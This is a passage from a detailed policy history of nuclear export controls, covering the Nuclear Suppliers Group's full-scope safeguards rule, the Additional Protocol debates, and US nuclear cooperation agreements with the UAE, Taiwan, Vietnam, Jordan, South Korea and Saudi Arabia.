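Tadeusz Strulak, a Polish diplomat who attended the London meetings and chaired the 1992 meeting in Warsaw, gives a blunter explanation in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993). He thought some suppliers were protecting their sales. Members tried to reopen the subject in the mid-1980s and failed again.

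The two explanations probably fit different countries. West Germany had belonged to the NPT since 1975 and accepted full-scope safeguards at home, so it could hardly object to the condition as an imposition of the treaty. Its contract with Brazil is the more likely reason for its resistance. Both trade and principle gave France reasons to resist, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. But France accepted full-scope safeguards as a condition of sale in 1991, while it was also deciding to join the NPT, and that timing favors Stewart's explanation.

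The break in meetings caused problems beyond this one issue. As early as 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that can drive enrichment centrifuges but also have ordinary industrial uses. The trigger list did not cover them. Because the group was not meeting, Britain wrote to other manufacturing countries separately, and most of them took years to adopt controls.

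### What changed by 1992

Individual suppliers kept adopting the condition in the meantime. Strulak lists Australia and Sweden in 1977, Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1978, and Japan in 1989. Each new adopter made the holdouts more conspicuous, but also more attractive to buyers that wanted to avoid inspection.

West Germany accepted full-scope safeguards as a condition of sale in 1990. It had opposed the condition at the 1985 NPT review conference, alongside Belgium and Switzerland. Shortly before the 1990 conference, a West German diplomat told the British that his government would probably limit its sales of listed items to countries with full-scope safeguards. He expected the change to have little practical effect, according to Nonproarchive's *Page 37 from FCO 177-779* (2023), a summary of the British record. The new policy would exempt existing contracts and items needed for nuclear safety,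 and the suppliers' common rule later included both exemptions. West Germany also had less to lose by then, because the Brazilian program had slowed in the 1980s. Only one of the program's eight planned reactors was ever finished.

*Nichtverbreitungsvertrag* (1991), a report in a German journal on the United Nations, says that Belgium and Switzerland still objected at the conference, now joined by Britain, Italy and the Soviet Union. Britain had wanted the condition in 1975. The conference ended without a final declaration because of a dispute over nuclear testing. But its drafting committee left a text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Fourth NPT Review Conference* (1990), that urged suppliers to require full-scope safeguards in "new supply arrangements." The text also said that governments should change existing nuclear agreements only by mutual consent, as India had argued over Tarapur.

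France announced in June 1991 that it would join the NPT and did so in August 1992. It then no longer had its main objection to requiring full-scope safeguards. By then, members of the suppliers' group could also adopt the rule without disrupting trade among themselves, because every non-nuclear-weapon state in the group already had full-scope safeguards under the treaty. The burden would fall on a small number of buyers outside the treaty.

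After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons program in Iraq, and it became clear that many of the group's members had sold equipment that went into it. Strulak regarded this as a major factor in reviving the group, which met in The Hague that March. The discoveries explain why governments were ready to tighten their rules in 1992 better than they explain why governments chose to require full-scope safeguards. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had already accepted those safeguards, so the new condition would not have stopped any sales to it. Much of what Iraq bought was dual-use equipment, meaning goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, which the suppliers covered in a separate list of about 65 items.

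The end of the Cold War had a less direct effect than one might expect, because the group had included members from both blocs since 1975, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union had been among those that wanted it to keep meeting. Strulak remembered that the "stiffness" of the London sessions had gone by the 1990s. The effect on France was probably more important, since France had been the main obstacle. Stewart thinks the end of the Cold War made it easier for France to give up its tradition of independence in nuclear policy.

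### The Warsaw statement

The group, by then 27 countries, met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992 and adopted a policy on full-scope safeguards that was little more than a page long. The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) gives the text.

The rule in clause (a) covers the nuclear facilities, equipment, components, material and technology on the trigger list, and therefore not dual-use goods. Under it, suppliers should not authorize the transfer of trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has an agreement with the IAEA that is in force, not merely signed. The agreement must require safeguards on all nuclear material in the state's "current and future peaceful nuclear activities." The words "and future" prevent a buyer from listing its existing plants for inspection and then building another one off the list.

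The clause requires a safeguards agreement but does not mention joining the NPT. A government that objected to the treaty in principle could therefore qualify, which soon mattered to Brazil. The rule does not apply to nuclear-weapon states, but the NPT's definition of that term excludes India, Israel and Pakistan.

Clause (b) allows transfers "in exceptional cases" when they are essential to the safe operation of existing facilities and those facilities are under safeguards. A supplier that wants to use the exception should inform the other members and consult them "if appropriate," but it does not need their approval. The clause does not define what is essential. A replacement valve for a cooling system presumably qualifies. Fuel is less clear, because a reactor cannot run without it but can be shut down safely when it runs out.

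Clause (c) exempts "existing agreements and contracts" from the policy, although the members stressed the importance of bringing all their sales into line with it. The exemption kept Kissinger's promise to France and spared buyers the kind of mid-contract change that India had complained of. But while a contract usually covers a particular plant, an agreement between governments may promise cooperation in general terms for decades, so a supplier could argue that a reactor it sold years later came under the old agreement.

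Clause (d) lets each member add its own conditions. The statement ends by urging all other exporters to adopt the same policy. The members needed their cooperation because any seller outside the group could take the business they refused. The members also agreed to keep supplying the new states of the former Soviet Union for a short period, mainly for safety reasons, until those states accepted safeguards.

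British officials wrote after the meeting that most members had already announced some version of the condition, but that the terms varied and implementation was "patchy". They thought the public commitment might be the most important gain.

A year later in Lucerne, the members wrote the policy into the NSG guidelines. Russia and Germany again disagreed about setting a deadline for ending the old contracts, and Nonproarchive's *Pages 198-201 from FCO 177-1349* records that they settled on "best endeavours" instead. The amended guidelines exempted agreements made by 3 April 1992 or, for countries that joined the group later, agreements made before they joined.

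In 1995 the members of the NPT met to decide whether to extend the treaty, and they endorsed the full-scope condition for new supply. The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes this as reflecting "the conviction of the international community." The endorsement shows that most recipients did not regard the rule as an imposition, but they had little reason to. They already had full-scope safeguards or had promised to accept them, and the rule removed the advantage of countries outside the treaty, which had been able to buy the same reactor with fewer inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan, which stood to lose from the rule, were not parties to the treaty and had no vote.

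### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil looked like the kind of buyers the suppliers had in mind. Both had stayed out of the NPT and imported reactors under item-specific safeguards, and both were developing enrichment plants that no inspector could visit. They had full-scope safeguards in force within two years of the Warsaw meeting, but most of the dates suggest that the suppliers' rule was not the cause.

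In November 1990 the presidents of Argentina and Brazil announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material, and the two countries began inspecting each other's plants. In July 1991 they renounced nuclear explosives and set up a joint inspection agency, ABACC. That December the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that amounted to full-scope safeguards, according to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International's *Agreement on Cooperation for the Development and Application of the Peaceful Uses*. The suppliers adopted their common rule four months later.

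Other causes go back further. Dunlap, in a University of Chicago dissertation, dates serious efforts at nuclear cooperation between Argentina and Brazil to nearly a decade before either returned to elected government. Brazil gave up its secret weapons program after adopting a new constitution in 1988. Argentina also lacked money, and halted work on a plutonium extraction plant in March 1990 as a result, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms*.

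Supplier conditions may still have contributed in other ways. The Argentine plant was meant to extract up to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two or three bombs, from the fuel of reactors that Germany and Canada had supplied. Both suppliers had kept a right of consent, so Argentina could not lawfully have run the plant on that fuel without asking them. The national policies also came before the suppliers' common policy. Canada had required full-scope safeguards since 1976, and West Germany, the main supplier to Argentina and Brazil, changed its policy around the time of the August 1990 conference, about three months before the two presidents' announcement. The timing suggests that the German change may have played a part, but the talks were well under way by then and the German policy exempted existing contracts.

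The Warsaw rule had a better chance of affecting ratification. The four-party agreement did not take effect until 4 March 1994, more than two years after it was signed, as the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 15 July 1981* (1995) notes. If either country had failed to ratify it during that time, every member of the group would have refused that country new sales. This gave supporters of the agreement a practical argument, though no available evidence shows that it decided the matter.

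The agreement may also have been easier to accept because Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's plants, with the IAEA checking both. Under their agreements with Germany and Canada, they had only been inspected. The special safeguards on the German sale to Brazil became redundant, and a 1998 protocol suspended them, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976*.

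Both countries later joined the suppliers. Argentina accepted the NSG guidelines in December 1992. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Brazil became a member in 1996, before it had ratified the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan faced the same rule in the same years but did not accept full-scope safeguards. The rule seems to have rewarded Argentina and Brazil for a decision they had largely made for their own reasons, and it did not lead countries without those reasons to make the same decision.

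### Sales to India and Pakistan

France had supplied Tarapur's fuel since the compromise of 1982. It stopped in 1993, when the original agreement with the United States ran out and French policy by then required full-scope safeguards. China, which had not joined the group, took over the supply in 1995. The group had anticipated in its Warsaw appeal that outsiders could supply what its members refused to sell.

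Stewart found that other governments were already worried in 1994 about plans by Russia, a member of the group, to sell India enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant. Russia relied on clause (c) for the plant, two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, because the Soviet Union had agreed to build them in 1988. The final contract dated from 1998, and American officials did not accept that the 1988 agreement covered it.

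Russia used the safety exception to ship fuel to Tarapur in early 2001, arguing that the two reactors needed it to run safely, although most of the other members had already told Russia that the shipment would go against its commitments. Tarapur was under IAEA safeguards, so the sale met that part of clause (b). The safety claim was weak, because a reactor short of fuel can shut down. If fuel counts as a safety item, the exception covers the main thing that a safeguarded reactor needs to import. Russia supplied Tarapur again in 2006.

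China joined the NSG in 2004. It had already built one power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and had signed a contract for another just before joining, and nobody seriously disputed that clause (c) protected both. In 2010 China's plan to build two more became public. China said they fell under an earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan, while the United States considered them new sales that needed an exemption granted by the group, which China did not request. Both reactors were running by 2017, and China has since built two larger ones near Karachi. The IAEA inspects all of these plants, but not the ones where Pakistan makes material for weapons.

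The group itself made the largest exception in September 2008, when an extraordinary meeting in Vienna agreed, at the urging of the United States, to allow sales to India's civilian nuclear program. India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, accept an Additional Protocol and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Its military plants stayed closed to inspectors. Supporters argued that the exception would bring more Indian reactors under inspection than the full-scope rule had in 16 years. Opponents replied that other countries had given up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities to get the trade India would now receive. The National Security Archive describes the exemption as a lasting problem for the nonproliferation regime.

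The suppliers could do little to stop Russia or China. No one has the authority to rule on whether fuel is a safety item or whether an old agreement covers a new reactor. The group decides by consensus, so a member accused of breaking the guidelines can block a finding against itself. Other members can protest or withhold their own cooperation, but they have other business with both countries and have usually decided that a few reactors under safeguards were not worth a larger quarrel.

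Still, neither country said it was free to ignore the rule. Each claimed an exception, which limited what it could sell without claiming another. Russia did not sign an agreement for further reactors at Kudankulam until December 2008, three months after the exemption. France and the United States also wanted to sell to India, and they waited too. The US government first promised India civilian nuclear trade in July 2005, then spent three years changing American law and persuading the other suppliers, which it would have had little reason to do if the guidelines had carried no weight.

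The full-scope safeguards rule worked best on supplier governments that were willing to turn down a sale as long as their competitors did too. It gave them a common standard to write into national law. Because of the rule, India got hardly any foreign reactors or fuel for about 15 years. It built its own reactors, ran short of uranium for them, and never accepted full-scope safeguards.

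## The Additional Protocol and the "gold standard", 2004–2015

Iran, Libya and North Korea all had full-scope safeguards agreements when they secretly acquired enrichment technology. In 2003 it emerged that a smuggling ring run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied all three. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, traces the technology to Dutch and German programs, from which Pakistan had stolen it three decades earlier. The suppliers' 1992 rule did little to prevent this, because full-scope safeguards rest largely on what a state declares.

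President George W. Bush responded in February 2004 by proposing that exporters sell equipment for civilian nuclear programs only to states that had signed the Additional Protocol. He also proposed that they refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have full-scale working plants. States that renounced the technology would get reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price.

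Neither proposal would have stopped Khan, because he did not apply for export licenses. Viski (2012), in *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, found no country that had gained the ability to enrich or reprocess through open imports since the NSG began. Countries had used smugglers, false paperwork and foreign scientists. The Protocol was still a sensible response, because it helps inspectors look for undeclared plants however a state obtained them. The export ban addressed a different danger, that a state might buy a plant lawfully and then leave the NPT.

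Almost every other NSG member rejected the ban. France suggested a list of criteria for buyers to meet, and Canada drafted one, but the United States held out for the ban until 2008. The members put off the broader question, whether to require the Protocol for all nuclear sales, until they had settled the rules for enrichment and reprocessing.

### Objections inside the NSG

The draft that NSG members discussed from late 2008 required a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology to have in force either an Additional Protocol or a "regional arrangement" that served the same purpose. The second option was a concession to Argentina and Brazil, the only members that refused to sign a Protocol. They could cite ABACC, their joint inspection agency, as such an arrangement.

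*Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs 2010) lists many reasons Brazil gave for refusing to sign the Protocol. At the 2010 NPT review conference, Brazil said it would not sign without more progress on disarmament, including a timetable. That June, its minister for strategic affairs, Samuel Pinheiro Guimarães, called the Protocol a tool of industrial espionage by advanced nuclear states. Other Brazilians argued that the country's constitution and the treaty making Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone already barred Brazil from having nuclear weapons.

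The last argument is weak, since the Protocol exists to check promises of this kind. The argument about disarmament is stronger. Like Bhabha in 1956, Brazil objected that the burden of inspection kept growing for states without nuclear weapons while the states that had them gave up little. Hibbs suspected that Brazil also had an unstated reason. The Protocol would require it to declare its stocks of high-level radioactive waste, which could reveal undeclared work from its past. Argentina said much less about its reasons. By 2011 Hibbs thought that it had no real difficulty with the Protocol and was holding back for the sake of its relationship with Brazil.

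South Africa had concluded a Protocol in 2002, so the condition would have placed no direct burden on it. It objected that the Protocol was voluntary and that making it a condition of sale would be discriminatory. Pretorius (2013), in *Nuclear Politics of Denial*, connects this objection to South Africa's membership of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Belarus was the only other NSG member in the movement, which held that Article IV of the NPT did not allow extra conditions on peaceful nuclear energy.

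Pretorius gives Egypt as an example of a country the condition would exclude. Egypt was in good standing with the IAEA, but it refused new non-proliferation commitments until Israel's nuclear weapons received international attention. South Africa also had commercial interests at stake, because it mines uranium and wanted to enrich it at home instead of exporting it raw.

South Africa's argument changed after the draft made an exception for Argentina and Brazil. Its chief representative, Abdul Minty, told Pretorius in 2011 that his government objected to this exception, not to the Protocol. He thought it hypocritical for the NSG to demand the Protocol from everyone else while excusing two of its own members. Hibbs, who wanted every state to adopt the Protocol, also attacked the exception. He pointed out that ABACC's agreement with the IAEA resembles ordinary full-scope safeguards and does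 not give the IAEA the Protocol's rights to look for undeclared activity.

Turkey had a different complaint about the draft, which told suppliers to consider "general conditions of stability and security" and whether the buyer had a credible reason for wanting the technology. Turkish officials feared that suppliers would treat Turkey as part of the Middle East and refuse to sell to it regardless of its own record. At the NSG's June 2010 meeting, Turkey surprised the other members by opposing any restrictions beyond those in the NPT.

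Several richer countries also resisted parts of the draft. South Korea planned to become a major nuclear exporter and did not want to lose the option of enriching uranium. Canada, Spain and Switzerland disliked a proposed "black box" rule, under which a supplier would deliver a working plant without the knowledge needed to copy it. Their companies might have wanted to improve imported centrifuges and profit from them.

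The G8 countries did not wait for agreement. In 2009 they began applying the draft as their own policy.

### The 2011 compromise

The NSG adopted new guidelines at Noordwijk in the Netherlands on 24 June 2011, after South Africa gave its consent during the meeting. The members had moved the Protocol from the list of criteria that a buyer must meet to a separate paragraph, 6(c), addressed to suppliers.

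The IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016) reproduces the wording. Suppliers should authorize a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology only if the recipient has full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force "or, pending this, is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements". Such agreements may include "a regional accounting and control arrangement" that the IAEA's board has approved.

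The Brazilian government and Viski read "pending this" differently. The government announced that the NSG had recognized Brazil's existing four-party safeguards agreement as an alternative to the Protocol. Viski reads the phrase as temporary permission, given in the expectation that Argentina and Brazil will eventually adopt the Protocol. Her reading fits the word "pending" better, but the paragraph sets no deadline, so Brazil can wait indefinitely without breaking the rule. Hibbs doubted that the difference would matter soon, because no holder of the technology was likely to sell it to Argentina or Brazil.

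South Africa also got a more general rule. The new text does not name ABACC, and Pretorius notes that South Africa and Egypt could in theory set up a similar arrangement.

Turkey gained less. The members deleted the passages about regional stability and credible reasons, but they let suppliers consider "any relevant factors" at their national discretion. Hibbs concluded that the deletion would change nothing in substance.

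The remaining criteria in paragraph 6 require the buyer to belong to the NPT and comply with it, have no serious safeguards breach before the IAEA's board, follow the NSG guidelines, and promise the supplier permanent safeguards on the transferred items. A supplier selling an enrichment plant should also seek a binding promise never to enrich above 20%, and should withhold the key design and manufacturing technology as far as practicable. Under a sentence on Article IV, these arrangements may not "abrogate the rights" of states that meet the criteria.

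The NPT criterion shut out India, and Indian newspapers accused the NSG of going back on the exemption it had granted in 2008. Hibbs rejects the charge. The exemption had expressly left sales of sensitive technology subject to paragraphs 6 and 7, and India knew at the time that the members planned to tighten them. France, Russia and the United States did not intend to sell India the technology anyway.

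At Noordwijk, Brazil also agreed to keep discussing the larger proposal, which would require the Protocol for all nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. The guidelines as revised in 2016 still required only full-scope safeguards for ordinary sales. In *Nuclear Energy and Proliferation in the Middle East*, Einhorn (2018) thought that the group could not reach consensus on requiring the Protocol even for that region.

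Individual suppliers could still require the Additional Protocol themselves. According to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026), the United States has done so since the Bush administration. It could also use its 123 agreements to ask for the enrichment limits that the NSG had refused to adopt as a general ban.

### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

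The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had renounced enrichment and reprocessing before it signed any nuclear agreement with the United States. In a policy paper of April 2008, its government said that demand for electricity was outgrowing the country's gas supply and that it wanted nuclear power. It promised complete openness about the program and said it would buy its fuel abroad to avoid the suspicion that enrichment at home would cause.

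US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice signed a 123 agreement with the UAE on 15 January 2009, five days before the Bush administration left office. The Obama administration signed a new version on 21 May and sent it to Congress the same day (Congressional Research Service, *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*). The new version came into force that December.

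Article 7 turned the UAE's policy into a legal duty by banning enrichment and reprocessing anywhere in the country. Einhorn (2018) points out in *US-Saudi civil nuclear negotiations* that the ban covers even the UAE's own uranium and anything it buys from other suppliers, so it goes well beyond the consent right in the nine criteria.

The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before it could receive any American nuclear exports. A statement at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (2009) described this requirement as a first for a US agreement.

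People soon called this combination the "gold standard." The Arms Control Association notes that the term strictly refers to the ban on enrichment and reprocessing, although members of Congress often use it to include the Protocol.

In return, the UAE could buy American nuclear technology and fuel. Its foreign minister, Abdullah bin Zayed, said at the January signing that the country would gain access to "significant capabilities and experience", according to RTTNews' *U.S., UAE sign Civilian Nuclear Deal*. The United States also consented in advance to the UAE sending its spent fuel to France or Britain. Obama's message to Congress, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, says that Article 12 leaves both countries' rights under the NPT unaffected. The UAE could therefore accept the ban without conceding that it had no right to enrich under the treaty.

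Strict terms also helped the UAE reassure American critics of the deal. Aaron Stein's *U.S. – UAE Nuclear Cooperation* reports that these critics worried about the country's lax export controls and its relationship with Iran. Einhorn observes that countries new to nuclear power value a US agreement as a seal of approval that makes it easier to deal with other suppliers. The UAE bought its reactors from South Korea, and NTI's *United Arab Emirates* lists four units in operation at the Barakah plant. The UAE government evidently still values the agreement's reputation, since the UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* advertises it as the "Gold Standard".

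The UAE probably gave up little of immediate use. A country with a few reactors can buy enriched fuel more cheaply than it can make it, and the UAE had already decided to buy it. But it lost the freedom to change its mind, and that loss would look worse if a neighbor later got the same American cooperation and kept the option to enrich.

### The equal-terms clause

An agreed minute attached to the agreement gave the UAE some protection against this. In it, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gave "any other non-nuclear-weapon State in the Middle East" in a nuclear cooperation agreement.

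The remedy is weaker than this promise suggests. If another state in the region gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details, which the United States must provide as far as its laws and its agreement with the other state allow. The UAE can then ask for consultations on "the possibility of amending this Agreement" to restore equal treatment. Menton describes the clause as permitting revision, and Einhorn more precisely as a right to consult about an amendment. The ban on enrichment would remain in force unless the two governments agreed on new wording and put it through review in Congress.

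The clause also covers only what the United States offers. If Russia sold a neighbor an enrichment plant, or Iran expanded its own, the UAE would have no claim under it. The clause still gave the UAE a useful argument in any later dispute, and gave Washington a reason to hold other Middle Eastern buyers to the same terms. Whether the 2026 Saudi agreement triggers the clause is left to the account of that agreement.

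### Taiwan, Vietnam, Jordan and South Korea

After 2009 the United States sought the same ban in its new agreements. According to Einhorn, a former State Department adviser on non-proliferation, American officials argued that a small nuclear program had no economic reason to make its own fuel, and that a country trying to do so would probably spend a great deal and fail. Most of the governments they approached answered that they had no plans to enrich or reprocess, but would not permanently give up their sovereign right to do so.

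Taiwan did accept one, in an agreement that came into force in 2014. Einhorn reports no reason from Taiwan's government, but its position made refusal difficult. Most countries do not recognize Taiwan, it cannot join the IAEA, and the agency inspects its plants under arrangements that involve the United States. Taiwan also depended on American support for its defense, and in 1988 the United States had pressured it into shutting down secret work related to nuclear weapons. Its acceptance is therefore weak evidence that other states would find the terms acceptable.

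Vietnam's agreement came into force in the same year with much softer language. Vietnam was among the governments that objected on principle to a binding ban. In the preamble, Vietnam states that it does not intend to pursue enrichment or reprocessing, but this statement is not legally binding. Some members of Congress complained that the administration had given up the gold standard, but Congress did not try to block the agreement.

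The United States would not offer Jordan the same compromise. Jordan has uranium deposits and wanted to keep the option of enriching. In 2010 the head of its atomic energy commission, Khaled Toukan, said that Jordan believed in the NPT as a universal treaty and would not accept further restrictions applied to one region or country. Einhorn attributes the firmer American position to the greater risk of proliferation in the Middle East. The UAE's clause was probably another reason, because a softer agreement with Jordan, unlike one with Vietnam, could have reopened the UAE's agreement. The talks stalled, and Jordan signed a deal with Russia for power reactors instead, but later dropped the project over its financing.

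South Korea was in a stronger position than any of these countries because it already ran a large nuclear industry and was selling reactors abroad. Its agreement with the United States was due to expire in 2014, and the two governments extended it for two years while they negotiated. Koreans who wanted looser terms argued for "nuclear sovereignty," meaning that the country should decide for itself how to make and treat its fuel. They often compared South Korea with Japan, which had received advance American consent in 1988 to reprocess spent fuel. They also pointed out that the storage pools for spent fuel at Korean reactors were filling up.

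American officials worried about the precedent and about North Korea. In 1992 the two Koreas had promised each other not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. The North broke that promise, but a plant in the South would have made it harder to demand that the North honor it.

The 2015 agreement gave each side part of what it wanted. South Korea did not renounce enrichment or reprocessing, and it received advance consent for some early steps in research on recycling spent fuel, but not Japan's general freedom to reprocess. It could enrich American-supplied uranium to less than 20%, but only if a joint high-level commission agreed. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States opposed any use of that option until President Trump reversed the policy in November 2025. The two governments have since been negotiating the scope of a Korean enrichment program that would not use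 American technology.

### Two agreements out of 26

Menton counted 26 US nuclear cooperation agreements in force in September 2026, and only those with the UAE and Taiwan met the gold standard. Supporters of the Saudi agreement cite this record to argue that the gold standard is the wrong measure, and Menton thinks they have a valid point.

The count makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was. Many of the agreements were made before 2009, and nobody was asking for these terms then. Some are with partners such as Japan and Euratom, which already had enrichment or reprocessing plants and were unlikely to close them for a US agreement. It is fairer to count only the governments without such plants that the United States asked to renounce them. Even among these, Vietnam, Jordan and South Korea refused. Of the two that accepted, one had already chosen the policy and the other relied on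 the United States for its security.

The ban on enrichment and reprocessing was an American negotiating aim that few partners accepted, so "standard" is a misleading word for it. The word fits the Additional Protocol much better. According to Menton, Argentina and Brazil were the only existing US partners without one in 2026, although many of the others would probably have adopted one without American pressure.

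## Saudi Arabia's refusal and the 2026 agreement

American talks with Jordan had stalled because Jordan would not renounce enrichment. Saudi Arabia refused both to renounce enrichment and to accept the Additional Protocol, but it kept negotiating for more than a decade, and the agreement it signed in July 2026 requires neither.

### A decade of talks

Saudi policy was once less firm. In a non-binding 2008 memorandum with the United States, the Saudi government said it intended to rely on the world market for nuclear fuel "as an alternative to the pursuit of enrichment and reprocessing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). The UAE announced much the same policy that year. The Obama administration began seeking a 123 agreement with Riyadh in 2012, and the first Trump administration tried again in 2018.

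By then Saudi Arabia wanted to make its own reactor fuel. In 2017 it approved a national plan for large and small reactors. Its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said in 2019 that the country wanted "the full cycle, from producing uranium, to enriching the uranium". In 2023 he said Saudi Arabia would make fuel from its own uranium "both for our national use and of course, for export". It also insisted on keeping the enrichment rights it has as a member of the NPT, according to *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, from J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group in Washington.

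The commercial argument for enrichment was weak. Saudi Arabia has no power reactor, and the Arms Control Association cites a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency that called the country's uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had given the Americans another reason to worry when he said in a 2018 television interview that "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible." Two Saudi foreign ministers later made similar remarks. None of them gave this as a reason to enrich uranium, but an enrichment plant would shorten the time Saudi Arabia needed to build a bomb.

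Saudi officials' public statements are less help in explaining the refusal of the Additional Protocol, but their record with the IAEA gives some indication. Saudi Arabia has had a full-scope safeguards agreement in force since 2009, but until 2024 it also had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection procedures for states with very little nuclear material. The IAEA repeatedly asked Saudi Arabia to give up the small quantities protocol. Saudi officials seem to have been reluctant about inspection in general, although for most of that time the country had little to inspect.

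In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the talks had made no significant progress because of "persistent differences" over the Protocol and enrichment. Neither government needed a quick agreement. Saudi Arabia had invited bids for two large reactors at Khor Duweihin, near the border with the UAE. By 2024 it had approved Chinese, French, South Korean and Russian bidders, but it kept extending the bidding and bought from none of them. One possible reason is that foreign reactors containing American technology might need US consent.

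Under President Biden, nuclear cooperation became part of a larger bargain. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* describes nuclear cooperation as a Saudi condition for establishing normal relations with Israel, a step Washington strongly wanted. In September 2023, American and Israeli officials told the press that the United States was considering a US-run enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. The American position on enrichment had therefore begun to soften before Trump returned to office.

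Many in Congress wanted to keep non-proliferation conditions on nuclear sales to Saudi Arabia. From 2020 to 2025, Congress limited the use of Export-Import Bank money for these sales unless the kingdom met such conditions. As a senator, Marco Rubio had written a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey requiring Riyadh to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. The bill did not pass, but a provision of the 2020 defense law stops a president from sending Congress the required proliferation assessment for a nuclear agreement with a partner that has no Additional Protocol. The president can waive this by reporting that the agreement would serve national security and not contribute to proliferation.

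Trump used the waiver in November 2025, about a week after he and the crown prince announced a framework for nuclear cooperation. The report to Congress blamed past "inaction and indecision" for letting competitors get ahead of American industry, according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. Rubio, by then secretary of state, later co-signed the memorandum recommending the final agreement.

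### The terms on enrichment and suppliers

Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and Prince Abdulaziz on 22 July. It runs for 30 years. Like every 123 agreement, it requires US consent before Saudi Arabia enriches American uranium or uranium from American equipment. Unusually, it also sets out how the two governments could reach that consent.

The two governments must first complete a two-year "Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study", which begins when the agreement takes effect. Conversion turns uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges enrich. The study must cover whether enrichment would be commercially viable in both countries and what technology might suit Saudi Arabia, including technology that American companies have yet to develop. It must also cover proliferation risks and whether the IAEA could apply safeguards. Enrichment can follow only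 if both governments then agree in writing.

A Saudi plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5%, which is enough for most power reactors. The limit could rise to 20% after a second study. If the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, enriching to 5% takes about 70% of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, and enriching to 20% takes about 90%. A stockpile at either level would reduce the work left to make a bomb, so the limits depend heavily on inspectors noticing any attempt to enrich further.

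The United States has not promised to supply a plant. Menton points out that the agreement does not oblige it to transfer sensitive technology and does not authorize the transfer of restricted data, which presumably includes enrichment technology. She thinks the study may only postpone the decision. Wright's statement that there was "no reason in the near term to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia" gives that view some support, and Trump went further, posting that there would be no enrichment at all. But Menton thinks the concession was unnecessary for a country with no reactor, because other agreements require American consent without describing how a partner might obtain it.

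Press reports suggest that if the study favors enrichment, the United States might build and run a "black box" plant, keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, in a black box or otherwise. If the study does not favor enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it after ten years, alone or with another partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). Because the NPT already allows Saudi Arabia to enrich under safeguards, this would amount to a ten-year ban, whereas the UAE accepted a ban without that time limit.

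The ten-year term, if it exists, may be in one of two confidential letters that came with the agreement. Congress has received both. One reportedly covers the arrangement with American suppliers, which the administration calls "an unprecedented commercial provision". In the public text, Saudi Arabia "agrees to partnering with Qualified Suppliers" for its reactors, its reactor fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. A company can qualify if it holds or is seeking a license from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or if it has Energy Department funding or authorization. The two governments can also add any other company in writing.

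Westinghouse is the expected winner and would build its AP1000 reactors in a project worth tens of billions of dollars. Its owners are Canada's Cameco and Brookfield Asset Management. But a cooperation agreement does not guarantee sales. The Arms Control Association notes that supporters of the 2008 agreement with India also expected reactor orders, but no American company has sold India a reactor since.

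In most 123 agreements, the other country accepts limits and inspections in return for access to American technology. In this one, Saudi Arabia got easier limits and inspections, and in return offered to give preference to American suppliers. Neither government has described the exchange that way, but the administration has presented that preference as a main benefit of the deal.

### The safeguards agreement compared with the Protocol

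Instead of the Additional Protocol, the two governments signed a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. It adds to the full-scope safeguards already in force in Saudi Arabia. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told reporters in September that the Protocol would be the "ideal setup", but he expected powers "very, very similar to those that you may find in an Additional Protocol" for enrichment, conversion and reprocessing (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*).

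| | US-Saudi safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | "Covered sites", where the two countries cooperate | Nuclear sites, and also mines, centrifuge workshops and fuel-cycle research anywhere in the country |
| Notice | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
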